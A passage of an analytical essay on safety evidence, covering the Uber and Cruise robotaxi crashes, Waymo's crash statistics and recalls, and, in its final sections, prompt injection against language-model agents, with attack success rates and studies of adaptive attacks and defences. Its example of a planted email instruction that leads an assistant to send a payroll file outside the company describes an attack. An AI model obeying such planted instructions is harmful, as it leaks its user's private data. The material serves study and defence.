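The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but according to the NTSB, if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, it could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross. A classifier that did this from early on might therefore have prevented the crash by itself, although the investigators did not estimate the effect of the label alone.

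At the recorded speeds, the SUV could have stopped within its braking limits if it had started braking at least about 2.2 seconds before impact. With 3.9 seconds left, it would have needed to decelerate at 2.7 metres per second squared, and its software allowed up to 7. A correct prediction before the 2.2-second point would have made the emergency procedure unnecessary, and the operator's inattention would not have mattered. A correct label with 1.2 seconds left would have changed almost nothing, because the software already predicted a collision by then.

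Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. This supports the idea that earlier recognition would have saved her, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier. By the time Uber resumed road tests that December, it had also made the software keep an object's history when the label changed, allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and relaxed the limits on emergency braking.

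Allowing for such crossings would probably not have helped on its own, because the new goal applied to pedestrians and the software never classified Herzberg as one. Keeping the history might have helped even with the wrong labels, because it would have made her sideways movement obvious. But the goals attached to "vehicle" and "bicycle" would still have biased the prediction toward travel along the lane, so the result is hard to guess.

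The NTSB report gives inconsistent explanations for why the software mislabeled the victim. According to one passage, it never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Another passage presents the error as an ordinary failure at a difficult recognition task. If the first explanation is right, more training might not have fixed the label without a design change.

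### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected one, it waited one second to check for a false alarm and to give the operator time to act. It then braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

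Removing the delay alone would therefore have had little effect. The collision was already unavoidable within the limits, so the alert and the gradual slowing would only have started a second earlier. Allowing hard braking to soften an impact would also have done almost nothing by itself, because the delay left only 0.2 seconds for it. Making both changes would have made a difference, but this would not show up if each change were tested separately.

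| Response with 1.2 seconds left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| One-second delay, then gradual slowing (actual) | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within the original limits | about 32 mph |
| The same, with braking allowed to build up four times as fast | about 22 mph |
| The same faster build-up, to the hardest braking the SUV could manage on that road | about 14 mph |

Only the first row is a finding of the investigation. The others are rough calculations from the recorded speeds and braking limits, and they leave out the extra time Herzberg would have had to walk clear of a slower car.

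Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be technically reasonable in a developmental system, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. A more reliable classifier would have produced fewer false alarms, so it might have improved safety indirectly by letting Uber drop the delay sooner.

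### The brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with an automatic emergency brake, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that brake on. The brake activated 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car missed her in 17 of the simulations. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results assume ideal sensors, and they don't fit the report's description of the brake very well. According to the report, the brake worked for pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph and could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The SUV was going slightly faster than 43 mph, and a reduction of 30 mph would have left it moving at about 13 mph. The investigation also cites a track test by Thatcham Research in the UK, which used the same car model and speed as in the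 crash and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. This is good evidence that the factory brake alone would have made the crash less severe, and might have prevented it.

Keeping the factory brake on would have taken some engineering. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash. The factory brake also had its own sensors and software, which reduces the risk of a common-cause failure.

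### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. In the dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only 2 seconds before impact, but the road was better lit than it looks in the video. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving towards the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so a driver in ordinary conditions would probably have first seen her from a shorter distance.

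The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It calculated that she could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. This estimate seems slightly pessimistic because the NTSB apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds the SUV needed to stop from the time left before impact. A car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed, so she could have braked nearly a second later and still stopped just short of Herzberg.

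The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. They did not mention the classifier in that statement, but they concluded in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations, including the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

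Research cited by the NTSB shows that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, and the operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Improving a classifier can therefore make the operator less likely to catch the failures that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the operator misses a fifth of those failures, which gives 2 collisions in 10,000 encounters. If a better classifier fails a tenth as often but the operator misses three fifths of its failures, the rate falls to 0.6 in 10,000, a reduction by a factor of about three instead of ten.

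Uber could have done more to keep the operator attentive. Its cars had cameras facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. Reviewing the videos more often or keeping the second operator might have prevented the crash, but a working brake would have been much more likely to. A supervisor would have had to check the right video in time, and the second operator's main job had been to record events on a laptop. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

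### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. Cruise published a redacted version of the engineering firm Exponent's review of the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from that review and from a law firm's report on Cruise's response.

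A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. That finding can only apply to the earlier part of the event, because in Koopman's timeline the software dropped its track of her 2 seconds before the robotaxi hit her and recognised her only intermittently after that. The robotaxi finally braked because something was in the road ahead.

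Exponent found that braking when the pedestrian entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact, although Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and came to a stop 1.78 seconds later. Its software could either keep it there or pull it over to clear the road. In a recall notice published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise explains that this depended on features of the collision, such as whether the impact was at the front or the side. The software misclassified this one as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

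The sensors' limited view was part of the problem. Just before impact, the car's own body hid all but the pedestrian's raised leg from the lidars used to assess collisions, according to a passage of the review quoted by The Autopian. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car finally stopped, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that a location error kept the car from recognising that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

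The car stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's body, and the car's software registered the spin as a fault in the vehicle's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman objects that the term overstates the safety of that state, since it means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The fallback in Tempe was too slow to help, and the one in San Francisco caused new injuries because it relied on perception when perception was least dependable. A better model of what lies beneath and beside a car would reduce this risk, but so would a rule that the car stays still after a possible collision with a person until someone has checked. Remote staff connected to the San Francisco robotaxi within 5 seconds of the impact, but it was already moving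 by then.

Staying still can also cause harm. Cruise's cars had drawn criticism for blocking traffic and emergency crews, and a stationary car may be hit from behind. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane while a remote operator looks, waiting is better whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 1 in 10,000. After the car hit an object that the software had assumed might be a person, the chance was surely much higher. On a railway crossing, where waiting could be deadly, the threshold would be higher.

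The law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. On that assumption, the admissions about the pullover are more credible than the claims about what the car could not have avoided.

### Causes without frequencies

Investigators can use recorded data to trace how a particular crash happened, but their report can't show how often the same weaknesses occur, because it starts from a case where they led to harm. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The NTSB report doesn't include how often the software switched labels in those encounters, or how often an operator or a lucky gap in traffic prevented a collision.

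Dividing one death by 50,000 trips would not give a useful rate either, because a single death is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 trips to 1 in 2 million. The estimate would also be biased upwards, since the route is in the report only because someone died there. Estimating how often such crashes happen requires data from a whole fleet, including the trips on which nothing went wrong.

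The evidence about operators has the same gap. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but it kept records of video checks only when they revealed a violation. Those 18 would be half of the operators checked if supervisors had checked 36, but only 1 per cent if they had checked 1,800.

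## What robotaxi fleets can show about reliability

Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, publishes how many miles its cars drive, so their crash rates can be calculated. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

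The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and state mileage estimates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where the robotaxis drive most. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by the company's own researchers. The paper on the first 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than the benchmark, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and a later one extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The newest numbers have not been peer reviewed, but the injury result has changed little.

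| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

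The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rate is exact, so they allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

An outside study found something similar on a smaller sample. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. The second figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent. The result also varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more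 in Austin, where the sample was small.

### Objections to the comparison

Drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark falls to about 700 injury crashes and the reduction to about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are on those measures.

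A second objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of newer cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, but the comparison still includes drunk drivers.

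Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, when there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo makes the good point that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not anyone is aboard, show about the same reduction as injuries. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the company concedes that it cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

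None of these objections looks large enough to cancel a reduction of 80 per cent or more, but they do make the second digit of each percentage doubtful. The finding also applies only to Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### How much a clean record proves

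Suppose a certain kind of crash happens at a constant rate of r per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. The probability of none in n miles is e⁻ʳⁿ. A fleet with no such crash in n miles can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made its clean record less than 5 per cent likely:

e⁻ʳⁿ < 0.05, which means r > (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

The upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. By this rule, 500 faultless approaches would have been enough for the underwater robot's target of 6 in 1,000.

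*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule to road deaths. The US average was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would need about 16 months.

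Waymo's total has almost reached 275 million miles, but the calculation assumes that nobody has died. The company doesn't report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its three crashes with serious injury or worse could include fatal ones. If none was fatal, the upper limit would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. It would rise to 1.7 if one was fatal and 2.3 if two were. Estimating a death rate near the national average to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. At the 2026 pace, driving that far would take more than 40 years.

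The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common. Human drivers would have had 58 serious-injury crashes, while the robotaxis had 3, and that difference is far too big to be luck.

This kind of evidence cannot realistically show that a system meets aviation targets, as Butler and Finelli argued in 1993. To support a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a system would have to run for about 3 billion hours without one, which would take three thousand cars 114 years of running day and night. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph, their entire record comes to about 18 million hours. Even for an event that has never happened, that record supports a limit of only about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is below the death rate for human driving, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 30 mph, so a robotaxi company can hope to test its cars against human drivers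 on the road.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no preference among the possible failure rates and then sees n hours without a failure, the probability of another m hours without one is

n/(n + m).

When m = n, this probability is one half. A year without a failure therefore gives even odds of a second failure-free year, and it supports 99 per cent confidence of avoiding failure for less than four more days. Greater confidence requires other reasons, such as a proof or a thorough understanding of the design. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasons could support a claim of 10⁻⁹ either.

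### After a software update

These calculations assume that the system stays the same and that future driving resembles past driving. Neither assumption quite holds for Waymo, which regularly updates its software and is expanding beyond its original operational profile. For example, the five cities in the comparison get little or no snow, but in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to operate driverless cars in Denver, where it snows every winter.

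Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. The strictest alternative is to restart the count with every release. At 3 million miles a week, roughly the fleet's pace in late 2025, a release in service for ten weeks would cover 30 million miles. If it had no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would still be 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the national average. Injury crashes are common enough to compare, since human drivers would have about 113 in that distance and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 20. The company would soon notice a release that made ordinary crashes much more common, but it would probably not notice one with a rare and deadly fault.

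Starting from zero seems too strict when most of the software is unchanged. Waymo says that it checks every release against a safety framework and a safety case before deployment, and that the crash record afterwards confirms that this process works. On that argument, the evidence should be counted in releases rather than miles. If a company had put out 20 releases without a serious fault, the same statistics would allow a chance of up to 14 per cent that the next one had such a fault, however many miles the 20 had covered.

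### Passing stopped school buses

On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a software release that contained a fault. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading. After the release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its stop arm was still out.

Waymo explains the cause of these violations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had for some time included features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem until the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Because of that change, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus it had stopped for. The cars had detected the bus, so a more robust detector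 would not have prevented the violations.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the way. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, no car was still running the faulty version. The company linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of the cases Austin's school district documented, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

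Austin had counted about two dozen violations by late January, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The August release may not explain all the earlier violations, because the Atlanta schools' count of nine goes back to May 2025, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

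One later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix could not have prevented this violation, because the software had stopped the car and the remote assistant made the mistake.

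The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. A pause would have removed the hazard without any change to the software. Waymo's best argument against a pause is that its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often. But a smaller restriction, such as routes that avoided scheduled bus stops at those hours, might have kept most of that safety benefit.

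In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, and the regulator says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The recall therefore left part of the problem unsolved, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The fleet drove at least four times as many miles between the fix and the following June as it had with the faulty release, so at an unchanged rate about 80 per cent of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only slightly more than half did, the rate per mile fell to about a quarter of what it had been.

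Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but school buses hardly run in summer and not every violation leads to a citation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA's inquiry does not establish that the new software is defective.

Waymo also says that it does better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. The published figures don't show whether this is true. Waymo's two dozen violations, spread over the 21 million miles it had driven in Austin by June 2026, come to about 1.1 per million miles. If Austin's roughly one million residents drive as much as the average American, human drivers commit about 1 per million miles. Waymo drove many of its miles after those two dozen violations, so its rate at the time was higher. But the human miles include freeways, where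 school buses don't stop, which lowers the human rate.

### The same fault in every car

Human drivers illegally pass school buses for different reasons, such as being late for work, looking at a phone, or not knowing the law. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that causes a mistake in one is likely to cause it in the others. This is a common-cause failure, as when cars of the same model can all be fooled by the same printed pattern on a stop sign. Shared software also spreads faults and fixes faster than human drivers pick up or lose bad habits. The August release spread the fault to about 3,000 cars within weeks, and the fix then reached all of them in 12 days.

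A shared cause can also affect many cars at once. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze in the street and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out.

A fault like the one with school buses hardly affects the average crash rate. None of the violations ended in a collision, so none appears in Waymo's crash figures. Suppose the fleet illegally passed 100 buses, and 1 in 1,000 such passes injured a child. The expected number of injury crashes would rise by 0.1, compared with the 183 that Waymo actually had, but the added risk would fall entirely on children getting on or off a bus.

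Shared faults also make the record less certain than the intervals in the table suggest, because the intervals treat crashes as independent. Suppose 1 release in 50 contains a fault that causes 100 injury crashes before the company can fix it. That adds an average of two crashes per release, but a run of 20 releases has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such fault. A fleet could therefore have an excellent record partly because it hasn't yet had a release with a fault like this.

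### What produced the low crash rate?

Waymo's crash rate measures the whole system, which includes learned components, several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, remote staff and limits on where and when the cars drive. The published data on crashes and miles do not show how much each part contributes.

A second recall shows how Waymo can reduce risk without a better model. On faster roads, its cars could slow down for a flooded lane but then drive into the water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While still working on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. If these changes made crashes in floods rarer, the crash rate would fall just as it would with a more robust detector.

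Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, instead of the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. Much of this reduction could come from never speeding, drinking or looking at a phone, which would make a car safer even if its perception was no better than a person's. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 88 instead of 169, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

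A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the parts of a driving system even in a single case. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. On those figures, the detector and the brakes did well. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same braking over the same distance, a car going 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including their speed.

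To measure how much the learned components contribute, researchers would have to change one part at a time. They could replay the same encounters in simulation with an older detector, without maps or without remote assistance, and count the collisions in each version. Waymo could also publish how often its cars request remote assistance and how often the response changes what they do. Without such data, another company cannot infer from Waymo's record that a similar model would be as safe with fewer sensors, poorer maps or a wider range of roads.

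## Hardening language-model agents and limiting what they can do

Waymo can use its crash record to estimate future risk because other road users rarely try to make its cars crash. A language-model agent that reads email from strangers, however, may face people who keep trying attacks until one works. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as writing text. The model receives a request and a list of tools, such as "search the mail" or "send a file". It writes a tool call, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next step.

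In prompt injection, text that an agent reads as data takes effect as an instruction. Suppose an office manager has an assistant that can read her mail and send files. She asks it to send the accountant the invoice mentioned in the accountant's latest message. While searching the mailbox, the assistant also reads a stranger's message with an instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task, it sends the file out of the company, even though the mail search and the file transfer both worked as designed.

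The attack is possible because the model receives the manager's request and the stranger's message as one stretch of text. It has learned which parts to act on only through training. In the system card (test report) for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that injection is especially dangerous when an agent can both see private data and act for the user. The manager's assistant can do both and would be of little use otherwise. A single text on a public web page can also affect every agent that reads it.

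### Training the model and adding classifiers

Developers can harden a model by training it on tasks in which an email or web page contains a planted instruction, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following that instruction. This is adversarial training with text instead of altered pixels. They can also add classifiers that check what enters and leaves the agent. Anthropic uses "probes" to inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. In some products, it adds a second classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous, and it calls the combination auto mode.

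The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, gives attack success rates in three settings. The figures below are for models that write out their reasoning before acting. Each percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

| Setting | Test | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
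| Operating a computer | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Web browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The safeguards were probes in the first two settings and auto mode in the browser. Hardening clearly worked, since attacks on Opus 5 without these safeguards succeeded about 8 to 13 times less often than attacks on the previous model.

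The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the zero in the last row, and notes that OpenAI conceded in December that injection may never be fully solved. The zero depends on auto mode and comes from only 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule used for robotaxis, up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Counting all 1,290 attempts would reduce that figure, but ten attempts on the same page are too alike to count as independent evidence.

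Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts on Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5, but with auto mode none succeeded on either. As with the stop-sign attacks, the attack success rate for the model alone poorly predicted the rate for the whole system.

Anthropic argues that the two layers of auto mode fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. Checking at different points makes independence more plausible but doesn't establish it. A planted instruction that closely resembles the user's own task is hard for either layer to recognise, so both could miss it for the same reason. A classifier that blocked every action would also score zero because it would let no harmful action through, so anyone choosing such a system needs to know how many harmless actions it blocks.

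Anthropic compares its models with other companies' models using a benchmark that it built with the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes, and other developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked across several models. The attacks try to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of succeeding against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, so an outside replication would be useful. However, the conditions did not obviously favour its own models, because it tested them without additional safeguards, which the other models may have had.

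Other developers publish fewer detailed figures. VentureBeat singled out the earlier card for Opus 4.8 for breaking down results by setting, which it says other developers' cards do not do. Anthropic has released newer models since July, most recently in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Cheaper models have improved too, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. This matters because companies use such models for quick, repetitive work, which can include reading a lot of text from strangers.

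### What happens after a hundred attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. As with an invented stop sign, one success is enough, so n independent attempts with a success rate of p each will fool the model with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent success rate for an attacker who adapts as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

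| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model becomes ten times harder to fool, an attacker has to send about ten times as many messages, which costs almost nothing. The attacker can also send one message to each of 100 offices. This gives the same 63 per cent chance that at least one office loses a file, and no office receives a suspicious number of messages.

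Real attempts on one model are not independent, though. The table compares the formula with Anthropic's benchmark results and with earlier Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
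| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower because successes cluster. Similar attacks on a model in the same scenario will probably have the same result. In the computer-operation test, all of the roughly 15 successful attempts against Opus 5 alone were in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5 per cent in that scenario and zero in the others, which gives an average of 0.54 per cent. At the average rate, ten attempts would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one success, but in the weak scenario the chance would be more than 50 per cent.

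Clustering benefits users whose work resembles one of the other 13 scenarios. It also helps an attacker who finds the weak scenario, because every user with the same model and a similar task shares the weakness. An average success rate doesn't distinguish between these two groups of users.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Each of these rates depends on the attacker as well as the model. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. Against the later Opus 4.8, 7 per cent of coding attempts succeeded. The newer model may have been less robust, but the test and the attacker may also have changed, so rates from different system cards do not show a reliable trend. Comparisons within one card, such as the one between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, are more reliable.

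The coding test in the Opus 5 card used Gray Swan's automated attacker on the new models after it had practised on earlier ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. In other ways, the test was harsher than real life, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker seldom knows exactly what the target is doing and risks detection with every attempt.

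Researchers have repeatedly found that defences perform much better against a fixed list of attacks than against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted instructions. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Success rates were as low as 1 per cent for the benchmark's own attacks, but reached about 95 per cent against both defences when attackers adapted to them. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which adaptive attacks defeated every defence tested, 12 in one and eight in the other.

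*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller effect. With a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. With a Llama model, the rate rose by 11.5 points instead of 20.1. Some defences that scored best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time once the attacker adapted.

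The paper traces these failures to two causes. Many defences judge each piece of text separately and never check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. Adversarial training also works poorly when training examples cover too few kinds of attack. The monitor in Zimmermann and colleagues' study had the same problem with sketches and cartoons. It was trained on one detector's mistakes and helped little with unfamiliar ones.

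*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups by using a language model to try to extract secrets that the tested model was supposed to keep. The attacking model made more than 20,000 attacks, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the tested model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all three secrets with their default safety settings on, though Claude took longer.

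The only defence that worked was a check in ordinary application code, which inspected each response before the user received it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This was probably an easy case for a filter, though, because the developers knew in advance what secret it had to look for. The office manager has no list of every sentence in her mailbox that would be harmful if leaked.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

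Designers can also assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limit the harm that results. The simplest method is to remove tools. If the manager wants only a summary of her mail, the assistant doesn't need a tool for sending files, and without one it cannot obey the stranger. Tool filtering automates this by giving an agent only the tools its current task requires. It doesn't help with the invoice, because that task needs both the mail search and the file transfer.

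CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, was built for tasks like this. It uses two language models and an ordinary program between them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts, which would handle the invoice roughly as follows:

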